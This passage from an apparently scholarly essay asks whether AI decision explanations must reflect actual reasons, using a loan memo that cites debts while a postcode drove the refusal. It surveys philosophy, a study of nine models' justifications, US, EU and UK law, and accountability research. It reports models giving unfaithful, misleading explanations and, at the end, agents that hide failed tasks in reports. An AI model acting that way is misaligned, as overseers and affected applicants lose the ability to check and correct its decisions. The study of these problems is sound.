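The argument would not excuse the loan memo. Babic and colleagues want a model to be reliable as well as justifiable, and they want people rather than machines to do the moral reasoning and write the justifications, but the model wrote the loan memo about its own recommendation. They also concede that decision makers can give false justifications, and they think the more a story misleads, the worse it is as a justification.

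Others who want AI systems to give reasons don't think that good reasons are enough. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ask for motivating reasons, meaning the information that actually contributed to a recommendation, and not "confabulations". They allow the explanation to be selective, and even to come from a simpler model, if that model is faithful to the original's behavior. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, think that people also need to know which norms and values guided an institution's use of a system, such as the one an Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. But they want this information to accompany a description of how the system works, and records that show whether the institution kept to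 its stated norms.

### Predicting later cases and finding faults

Institutions need decisions to be predictable as well as acceptable. A bank makes thousands of lending decisions, and its managers use the reasons given for some of them to anticipate the rest. After reading the memo, the head of credit may assure customers with few debts that they are unlikely to be refused. That assurance will be wrong for customers the AI refuses because of their postcode.

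Even so, the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' experiment did almost as well with explanations from another model. A reason that played no part in a decision can therefore be a good guide to later decisions, as long as it usually occurs with the reason that produced the decision. It is a poor guide when only one of the two is present, as with an applicant who has no debts but a bad postcode.

Finding faults depends more on knowing the reasons that produced the decision. Baum and colleagues describe Herbert, a personnel manager who puts an applicant called April in his top three, while his company's hiring system leaves her out. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have rejected April because people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice to follow or overrule the system is arbitrary. A list of good reasons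 for rejecting April would make his position worse, because he would be weighing considerations that the system never used.

If the system had relied on a mistaken record of April's work experience, an explanation that showed this would lead Herbert to check her CV. Baum and colleagues call this a disagreement of fact. In a disagreement of relation, Herbert and the system start from the same facts but treat them differently. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system might count the bribe as a reason against hiring her, or it might merely stop counting Yale in her favour. Herbert might accept one of these and reject the other. A counterfactual explanation, that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, wouldn't show him which one the system did. The credit officer's test has the same limit, because it shows that the postcode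 matters but not how the model uses it.

Baum and colleagues are most concerned with who can be held responsible. If Herbert rejects April on the advice of an accredited system and has no way of knowing that it is biased, they don't think he is morally responsible for discriminating against her. A plausible justification would leave him just as ignorant of the bias. The head of credit who signs the memo is in the same position, so there may be nobody at the bank who can fairly be blamed for a refusal, even though every refusal is signed.

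### Forbidden motives

The premise that a decision's acceptability depends on the available reasons is harder to defend when there are good reasons for opposite decisions. Silveira discusses an insurance dispute about a woman who was opening the boot of her parked car when a moving car hit the car next to hers, which then hit her. Which of two insurers had to pay depended on whether she was an "occupant" of her car, and a lawyer could write a respectable argument either way. The arbiter worked through the statute, a dictionary, earlier cases and the laws of other Canadian provinces before deciding that she was not. Silveira thinks this search made the decision better justified, even if the arbiter would have reached the same answer without it. If that is right, how someone reached a decision can affect how well justified it is.

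Claude Sonnet 4 made opposite decisions on two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. Each decision might have been defensible, but the available reasons were the same in both files, so they can't explain why the decisions differed.

Some moral rules also restrict what may influence a decision. Babic and colleagues suggest that people may want to keep race out of the ranking of patients for kidneys, whatever the consequences. An algorithm that counted race would break this rule even if there were excellent medical reasons for the place it gave a patient.

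Another example from Babic and colleagues counts against their conclusion. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates organs by legitimate factors, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't always lead people to trust it. But the stated legitimate reasons for a patient's place would be the same whether or not the algorithm counted the car. People lose trust because they learn that it did. Babic and colleagues accept that a justification may draw on an analysis of the process as well as of its outcomes. That is sensible, but it makes the decision's causal history relevant again, when their argument was supposed to make it irrelevant.

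Babic and colleagues agree that the analogy with appeals has a similar exception, since a trial judge's having taken a bribe would matter on appeal however sound the written opinion. They treat this as an extreme case, but an undisclosed bias differs from a bribe mainly in being harder to prove. *Judicial Sincerity* goes further and argues that judges have a duty to give sincere public justifications, against critics who fear that too much candour would damage the courts' legitimacy.

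Lawyers call a reason that conceals the real one a pretext. Experiments with people show how easily an acceptable reason can hide an unacceptable one. In the three studies in *Constructed Criteria*, participants assigned men and women to jobs associated with one sex. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the candidate of the preferred sex had, rather than claiming that the men and women had different strengths. A superior who saw one file might find the criteria reasonable, and would see the pattern only by comparing several.

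### Whether anyone can find the operative reasons

Babic and colleagues also have a practical objection. They think the search for a large model's motivating reasons is bound to fail, and that methods such as LIME offer rationalisations instead. The weights LIME gives for one applicant may be quite different from those it gives for the next, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

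Babic and colleagues compare the search for how a model decided to asking a child why he threw a rock at a window and hearing that he moved his left arm, bent down and picked up the rock. The parent wants to know why he thought it was acceptable. But most parents would also want to know whether he was angry with the neighbours or aiming at his sister, and neither the arm movements nor a moral defence would tell them. The postcode's influence similarly helps explain the credit decision without describing the model's mechanics or justifying the result. The credit officer found that influence by rerunning the application, without tracing any of the model's arithmetic. Babic and colleagues are probably right that nobody can give a complete account of how a large model decides, but a manager or regulator seldom needs one.

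### Reasons that bind later decisions

A defender of justification could reply that stated reasons should bind whoever gives them. Sherwin notes in the *University of Chicago Law Review* that modern judges openly admit to making law for later cases when they explain a decision. Some announce an explicit rule, and others state principles from which people can work out future results.

Suppose a regulator held the bank to its memo in this way. Having refused this applicant for debts above half of income, the bank would have to refuse everyone with such debts, and it could not refuse anyone else without publishing another reason. Customers could then predict its decisions, and critics could challenge the rule itself. The bank would also lose business by inventing a reason, because it would have to turn away heavily indebted people in the postcodes it liked.

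Under some conditions, this would restore much of what a reason lacks when it did not produce the decision. The reason has to be specific, since "existing debts" without a threshold rules out very little. The timing of the commitment also matters. The discrimination in *Constructed Criteria* disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicants' sex. The bank writes its memo after seeing the file, so it could choose a rule that fits this applicant and go on disadvantaging people like them.

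Babic and colleagues see the appeal of consistency. They imagine a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, notice that this has led to a racial imbalance, and switch to treating the poorest. The final totals may look balanced, but Babic and colleagues think the process may still be objectionable and that the doctors should at least disclose and explain the change. Someone who cared only about whether good reasons were available would have no grounds to object if each policy had one.

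Writing down a rule doesn't change the model, however, so the bank would have to check every later recommendation against the rule or build the rule into the system. The bank could still use a model. Babic and colleagues point out that a law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores, and use a model to find the best way of combining them. The bank could likewise limit its model's input to debts and income, leaving out the postcode. Binding the bank to its stated reasons therefore works best when it makes those reasons the ones that produce the decision.

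### Nine models under questioning

Anyone who relies on justification alone needs to know how well models can justify their decisions. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. From each response, they kept both the reasoning before the verdict and the justification the model presented to the user.

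Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each text by its most prominent type of argument, such as an appeal to values, an established rule or consequences. Argumentation theorists have listed critical questions for each type. For an appeal to consequences, one question is how likely those consequences are. Claude adapted the questions to the dilemma, and the model under test answered them separately for its reasoning and its justification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then scored the answers on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and human reviewers settled the rest.

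The models mostly defended their answers well, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 18.2% of the scored defences failed on any criterion. But the researchers had chosen dilemmas with more than one defensible answer, so a good defence is weak evidence of why a model chose its answer.

The researchers could compare reasoning with justification for only eight models, because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning.

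| Model | Text that served as its reasoning | Dilemmas in which the type of argument differed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Summary from Google | 20.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Reasoning trace | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reasoning trace | 21.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | Reasoning trace | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Reasoning trace | 23.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | Steps written on request before the answer | 33.5% |
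| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary from Anthropic | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | Steps written on request before the answer | 42.0% |

The models weighed possible actions against values in about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications. Appeals to consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models shift towards consequences when they address a reader because consequences are easier to defend in a short text. Someone who saw only the justifications would overestimate how often the models had reasoned from consequences.

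A change in the type of argument doesn't prove that a justification is unfaithful. Reasoning that weighs both values and consequences may get one label while a fair summary of it gets the other. A match doesn't prove faithfulness either, since the loan model's trace and memo could both cite debts and omit the postcode. A single model assigned all the labels, and another might have classified some texts differently. The highest figure, for Llama 3.3, is the least reliable because the model often didn't follow the required format, and the software then treated its whole first response as reasoning. For the four models with full reasoning traces, the type of argument changed in only 21% to 23% of dilemmas.

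The polished justification was slightly harder to defend than the reasoning. The reasoning scored between 0.017 and 0.037 higher on six of the seven measures, and there was no clear difference on the seventh. The procedure may have caused this. Models normally don't have access to their earlier reasoning, so the researchers supplied it again when they asked about it. A model defending its reasoning therefore had access to both texts, while a model defending its justification had only the justification.

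The scoring also penalises second thoughts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on at least one criterion in 54.8% of its defences, usually because its answers left the original conclusion with too little support. Across all the models, weak defences used words such as "might" more often and openly expressed more doubt. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a model that evades a question from one that rightly concedes a point. A bank that chose its model by this score could get one that defends its refusals firmly and seldom admits that a case was close.

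## Whether law asks for the actual reasons

Some laws require the actual reasons for a decision, some accept any reasons adequate to support it, and others require only a description of the system or the decision. The kind of law that applies determines whether the loan memo may cite the applicant's debts and omit the postcode. If the law requires the actual reasons, a refusal may be unlawful when the bank's defence omits them, even if that defence is otherwise strong.

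### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives American credit applicants a right to the specific reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons, and telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender with a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

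Lenders must explain a refusal faithfully, but the explanation can be brief. The commentary advises against listing more than four reasons, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, a notice may cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Lenders may also choose among methods of picking the principal reasons, so two honest lenders could give different reasons for refusing the same application.

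The duty applies to the notice that the applicant receives, not to internal memos, but a notice copied from the loan memo would leave out the same factor. It is hard to argue that a factor that reverses the recommendation in 60% of trials is not a principal reason, so an American bank that named only the debts would probably be in breach, even if the debts were also a principal reason.

The commentary assumes a scorecard that gives points for each factor, but a language model has no such points. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said lenders had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, so it is no longer official guidance.

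The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. Courts can still adopt the circular's interpretation, and applicants can still sue. But the bureau is less likely to act. It revoked nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025 and has dismissed most of its enforcement actions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026.

Regulation B doesn't prescribe how a lender should establish that its reasons are accurate. Lenders must keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons, usually for 25 months for consumer loans. But they have no express duty to keep the version of the model that made the decision. Without that version, nobody could reliably repeat the credit officer's test with the postcode.

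### Automated decisions in the European Union

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her indicated very good credit. But the profiling that led to the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy.

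The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions made solely by automated means. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used it. A formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

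The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual test measures. They also held that if the real profile differed from the result she had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the real profile, and could not describe a more presentable calculation instead.

The Viennese court that referred the case had wanted to go further. It asked whether CK was entitled to enough information to check that the explanation was true, and warned that companies could otherwise give false ones. Its expert had listed what she would need, including her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her verify all this, the company would also have to list scores calculated with the same rule for the six months before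 and after hers.

The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It treated verification as a question of whether the company held correct data about CK, which another part of the right of access already covers. CK therefore has a right to a true explanation, but the judgment gives her no general right to the means of testing it, which leaves the Viennese court's worry largely unanswered.

A regulator or court can see more than the person affected by the decision. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the person may see. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. The Viennese court had suggested using such access to compare the explanation with what the company did. The Court of Justice required the authority or court only to balance the competing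 interests, but its ruling does not prevent the comparison.

The bank's head of credit signs each refusal, so the bank might argue that its decisions are not solely automated. The Court of Justice limited that argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. The rule may therefore still apply to the bank if the head of credit relies entirely on the memo.

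### Descriptions of a system or a decision

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Someone harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include assessing people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 86* notes that the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

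The bank could accurately describe the system's role by saying that the model recommends and the head of credit decides. The "main elements" are harder to describe because the text doesn't make clear whether they are the factors that influenced the model or the grounds on which the bank chooses to rely. If they are the bank's grounds, a memo about debts might be enough.

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date under the amended *Article 113*, but it may be of little use for another year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that these include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. For credit assessment, they apply from 2 December 2027. Until then,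 a bank can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22C to the UK GDPR, the country's version of the European regulation. An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone by solely automated means must give that person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22C doesn't mention reasons. Article 15 still gives people a separate right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling when they interpret that right, but it doesn't bind them because it postdates Brexit.

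The safeguards in Article 22C apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. A head of credit who reads the memo carefully and thinks about the applicant's debts may look meaningfully involved, and the bank could then argue that Article 22C does not apply. But the debts may not be why the AI recommended refusal. An unfaithful memo could therefore help the bank avoid the duty to let the applicant contest the refusal.

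### A duty on officials to inquire

Most of these duties fall on the organisation that gives an explanation. English public law also places one on officials who rely on what others tell them. It is named after *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, which the House of Lords decided in 1976. A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan because he thought its conduct unreasonable. The Lords ruled that he had no adequate basis for that view. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information he needed to answer it.

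The Tameside duty binds public bodies, so it would apply to the regulator who inspects the bank but not to the head of credit. It is also lenient, because officials decide how far to inquire and courts intervene only if no reasonable official would have stopped where they did. A regulator who dismissed the applicant's complaint after reading the memo might therefore have acted lawfully. But Arcuschin and colleagues, among others, have shown that models leave influential factors out of their explanations, and rerunning one application takes little effort. As such evidence becomes better known, it will be harder to defend a regulator who never asks for a rerun.

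The Court of Appeal was more demanding in *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Public bodies in Britain have a separate statutory duty to consider equality, and the police had never tried to establish whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the details confidential for commercial reasons, but the judges ruled that this did not relieve the police of their duty. They did so without finding that the software was biased. A public lender that accepted a supplier's explanation without testing it could face the same criticism.

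### Reasons that agencies give in time

American courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds that the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The commission relied on what it took to be established judge-made rules about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the decision. The commission's lawyers also defended the decision by appealing to the commission's special experience. The Court refused to consider this argument because the commission itself had not relied on it.

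The commission took the case back, reached the same result based on its experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The *Chenery* rule had prevented its lawyers from supplying a reason that the commission had not adopted, but it had not required anyone to find out why the commissioners wanted the order. The commissioners reached the same result on different grounds, which suggests that their first stated ground may not have been essential to it.

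The rule depends on when a reason is given. A reason that an agency puts on paper when it acts seems more likely to be genuine than one its lawyers think of a year later to win a case. This is a fair assumption about people, although officials can invent reasons in advance too. It is much weaker for a language model, which can produce a recommendation and a respectable set of reasons within seconds. If a federal agency adopted the loan memo as its own explanation when it refused a loan, the debts would be on record in time to satisfy *Chenery*.

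Courts seldom look beyond such a record to how the decision was made. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he prepared an order on fees at the Kansas City stockyards, including how he studied the evidence and consulted his staff. The Supreme Court held that he should not have been questioned about this, and compared him with a judge, whom litigants can't question about how he reached a ruling. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questioning where there was a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

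There is less reason to shield a minister from questions when the decision came from software. Rerunning a model takes up none of the minister's time and need not expose private advice from staff. A court might therefore permit a counterfactual test of the model while refusing to let lawyers question the official who signed the decision. Neither *Morgan* nor *Overton Park* settles the point, because both concerned human decision makers.

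### Contrived reasons and pretext

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court did examine whether an agency's stated reason was its actual one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and other records showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his time in office. His staff had looked for another department to request it, and had tried elsewhere before the Justice Department agreed.

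A majority of the Court thought that the evidence before Ross could support a citizenship question, but a different majority sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed contrived. The ruling conflicts with the view that a decision needs only a good justification. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before overturned an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

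But the ruling is narrow. The Court accepted that officials may have unstated reasons as well as the stated one, and that judges may not reject a decision merely because of them. If both the debts and the postcode had influenced the model's decision, an agency could argue that the debts were a genuine reason, though not the only one. The challengers in the census case also had an unusually full set of documents, while the loan applicant has only the memo, which contains no hint of the postcode.

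Pretext is a more familiar issue in discrimination cases. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an employee first presents facts that suggest discrimination. The employer then offers a lawful reason, and the employee can try to prove that this reason is a pretext. Many American courts have used the same steps in lending cases.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described the usual test of causation in employment cases as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The credit officer did this with the postcode. But to win a discrimination claim, the applicant would need to connect the postcode with a legally protected characteristic, such as race or religion.

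A further difficulty is that an AI system's explanation can be unfaithful without anyone lying. Many American courts hold that a mistaken reason is not a pretext if the employer honestly believed it, and the head of credit may honestly believe the memo. The Supreme Court considered a human version of this problem in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). A hospital executive had dismissed Vincent Staub, an army reservist, partly because of accusations from supervisors who were hostile to his military service. The Court held that an employer can be liable for such a dismissal if a supervisor acts out of that hostility, intends the dismissal and helps to cause it.

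Courts would have difficulty applying that test to a language model because it is unclear what would count as the model's hostility or intention. A bank that sincerely relies on an unfaithful memo might therefore be harder to sue for intentional discrimination than one that relies on a prejudiced loan officer. Claims about discriminatory effects, where a statute allows them, avoid this problem because they don't depend on motive.

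### AI output as evidence in court

Courts also receive AI output as evidence, and the American rules for this have a gap. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert witness who relies on an AI system has to show that its methods are reliable. The rule does not clearly apply to a witness who only ran the system. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

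The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to apply the standards for experts to such output, and published a draft for comment in August 2025. Many respondents found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided against another round of comments, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are moving towards shelving the project.

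The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to "explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". If nobody could explain the process, judges should usually exclude the output. But the committee's draft note would allow an expert to instead describe how developers trained the system and cite validation studies that found a low error rate. In exceptional circumstances, a court could admit the output based on such studies without any expert.

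This tests whether the output is likely to be right, not whether its explanation is faithful. If the bank's model predicts defaults accurately, validation studies could support its prediction that an applicant will default, even though its memo omits the postcode. But if the bank offered the memo to prove why it had refused the loan, the relevant evidence would be tests of whether the model's memos correctly report what influences it, not studies of how well it predicts defaults.

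Some of the draft note's other suggestions would help with such tests. Judges would consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators have access to the system, and whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works. A party with that access could change the postcode and run the application again.

Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from reporting what another person told them, to statements by AI systems. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the existing rule probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and lawyers can't cross-examine an AI process. They can question a language model, but its answers may also misreport how it reached its decision. They would usually learn more by running the model again with one fact changed.

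### The loan memo under each duty

The table applies these rules to a memo that cites only debts, although the postcode also influenced the recommendation. For *Tameside*, *Chenery* and *Department of Commerce*, the lender is a public body. None of the rules expressly requires a counterfactual test before anyone relies on the memo.

| Legal rule | What the memo could omit | Proof of faithfulness required |
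|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (United States) | How the postcode counted; not the postcode itself, if the notice to the applicant copies the memo | The reasons must be accurate, but no test is prescribed |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | The formula and the detailed steps; not the use of the postcode | None that the applicant can demand; an authority or court can obtain the underlying information |
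| Article 86 of the AI Act | The postcode, if "main elements" means the grounds on which the bank relies | None specified |
| Article 22C of the UK GDPR | Arguably the postcode, since the duty is to give information about the decision; Article 15 may require more | None specified |
| *Tameside* | Any factor that a reasonable official would not have asked about | Reasonable inquiry by the official |
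| *Chenery* | The postcode, if the debts are an adequate ground | None; the ground must be the one the agency gave when it acted |
| *Department of Commerce* | The postcode, if the debts were also a genuine reason | None at first; strong evidence of a contrived reason can defeat the decision |
| Draft Rule 707 (not in force) | The postcode, if the memo is not itself the evidence and the prediction is shown to be reliable | Proof that the output is reliable; proof about the reasons only if the memo is offered to show them |

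## How answering to a superior changes what is reported

Each of these legal rules makes somebody answer for a decision, in the hope that people will decide more carefully if they must explain themselves. Under some conditions they do, but under others they tell a powerful reader what that reader wants to hear, or concentrate on defending what they have already done.

### People who expect to explain themselves

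*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who expect to justify their judgements to someone else. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its view. When they don't know, and haven't yet made up their minds, they tend to think harder and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. Once they have committed themselves to a judgement, they mostly look for arguments that they were right. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that careful thinking is most likely when the audience is also well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and method than about getting a particular answer.

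One of the experiments behind the review produced all of these effects. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. The others expected to explain their opinions on tape to another participant. The researchers described this person as liberal or conservative, or didn't reveal the person's views. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating a position, and others wrote them down afterward.

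The researchers scored positions from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal. They also scored the complexity of the written thoughts, from 1 for seeing only one side of an issue to 7 for seeing several and relating them to one another.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position stated first | Position, thoughts written first | Position, position stated first |
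|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who expected to face someone whose views they didn't know wrote the most complex thoughts, but only if they wrote them before taking a stand. Among people who had already taken a stand, those who expected to explain it wrote simpler thoughts than those who answered anonymously. The differences were modest, and even the highest average was low on the complexity scale.

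Only participants who wrote down their thoughts first shifted their positions towards the audience's. They seem to have reasoned their way there, because the shift shrank once Tetlock and his co-authors allowed for the arguments in the participants' notes. The researchers had expected a quick, almost automatic shift.

People can also come to believe what they have tailored for someone else. In a 1978 procedure that Pinelli (2022) describes, participants read a short essay about a person and then describe him, without naming him, to a listener who has to identify him. Participants who know that the listener likes him often describe him more favourably, and later remember him more favourably too. An employee who has adjusted a report to suit a superior may therefore defend it sincerely.

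The audience in the 1989 experiment had no power over anyone's career. Tetlock and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fox and Staw that was closer to a workplace. Decision makers in that study were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. The study found that accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept over what was most accurate.

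Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that intelligence analysts may learn to support politicians' mistaken views if their careers depend on politicians' approval. One remedy is to judge analysts on their methods instead of their conclusions, but analysts may then focus on convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous. A language model can do this more easily than a person, because it can write a rigorous-looking account of its method in seconds.

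If a person had written the loan memo, this research would give grounds for concern, because the memo is written after the recommendation and the writer may know what the reader prefers. A language model may or may not respond to those circumstances as a person would.

### How much a biased subordinate can credibly report

Reports to superiors can also lose detail simply because the two sides want different things. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled this in 1982. In their model, a sender has some information and a receiver must act on the sender's message. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't check it.

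Suppose a human loan officer knows the largest loan an applicant can safely carry. This amount, *θ*, is a fraction of the bank's maximum, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The officer sends a message to the head of credit, who chooses the loan, *y*. The head of credit's loss is *(y − θ)²*, which is smallest when the loan equals the safe amount. The officer earns commission and has a loss of *(y − θ − b)²*, so he or she wants a loan that is larger by *b*. Both know *b*.

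When *b* is 0.1, exact reports don't stay truthful. If the head of credit believed them, an officer whose applicant could carry 0.5 would report 0.6. The head of credit would learn to subtract 0.1, and the officer would then add more. A cruder report can stay truthful, in which the officer says only "small" (below some value *a*) or "large" (above it). The head of credit then lends the middle of the reported range, which is *a/2* for "small" and *(1 + a)/2* for "large".

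The line holds only if an officer whose applicant is exactly at *a* is indifferent between the two words. The loan that this officer wants, *a + b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two loans on offer:

*a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]*, which gives *a = ½ − 2b*

For a bias of *b* = 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.3 and the two loans are 0.15 and 0.65. An officer at the line wants a loan of 0.4, which is equally far from both. A scheme with *N* messages is possible only if *2N(N − 1)b* is less than 1. Three messages require a bias below about 0.083, so an officer with a bias of 0.1 can use no more than two. At a bias of 0.25 the dividing line reaches zero, and at that bias or any higher one, nothing the officer says is informative.

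Both the officer and the head of credit do worse with two messages than they would with exact reports. The head of credit's average loss is 0.083 with no messages and 0.031 with two, and would be zero with exact reports. The officer's average loss is 0.041 with two messages, but would be only 0.01 if the head of credit always knew the exact amount and lent it. The officer would gain from a binding promise to report exactly, but would be tempted to break it for each applicant.

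Nobody is deceived in this model, because the head of credit knows how biased the officer is and so interprets "large" correctly and lends the right amount on average. A head of credit who had never heard about the commission could be misled.

A superior can also gain by being vague. In *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), an auditor decides whether a manager's report is acceptable, and the manager wants to inflate it. Exact guidance from the auditor would help the manager game her standard, so she steers him with vague remarks and sometimes silence. This is a strategic reason to prefer an audience whose views are unknown, as in Tetlock's experiments, since subordinates can't simply supply what a superior wants if they don't know what it is.

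### When the reader can check

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an analysis of verifiable claims, where the sender can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. In a simple example, sellers hold certificates stating the quality of their goods, from 0 to 1, and a buyer pays a price equal to the quality he expects. If he took silence to mean average quality, 0.5, every seller above 0.5 would show the certificate. Silence would then indicate goods below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would show theirs too. The argument repeats until only the seller of the worst goods has nothing to gain by disclosing, so a buyer who assumes the worst about silent sellers gets full disclosure.

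That assumption is reasonable only if the buyer knows that the sellers have certificates. In 1985, Ronald Dye studied the case in which the buyer doesn't know this. If half the sellers have no certificate, a silent seller often has nothing to disclose, and the buyer should expect silent sellers' goods to be worth about 0.41 on average. A seller whose certificate shows less than 0.41 can then safely hide it. Disclosure will also be incomplete if producing evidence is expensive, or if buyers are too trusting to draw conclusions from silence.

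The loan memo fails these conditions. The head of credit can confirm the applicant's debts from the file, but not that the debts determined the recommendation. The missing postcode doesn't look suspicious either, because nobody has told the head of credit that there was anything to disclose about it. Scepticism would work better if the head of credit could order reruns with chosen details changed. The bank could then require each memo to list the changes that would reverse the recommendation, and could check any it doubted.

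Both theories describe senders who prefer one outcome to another. A language model's reports might be similarly biased, for instance because developers train models partly on people's approval of their answers, but only experiments can show whether they are.

### Agents that don't report failure

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools, such as a file reader or a web search, and then sends its user a final report. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents hide failures in that report, as employees sometimes hide bad news from their bosses. They call it upward deception when the report makes a task look successful although the agent's actions show that it failed. The user, like a distant decision maker, sees only the report. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

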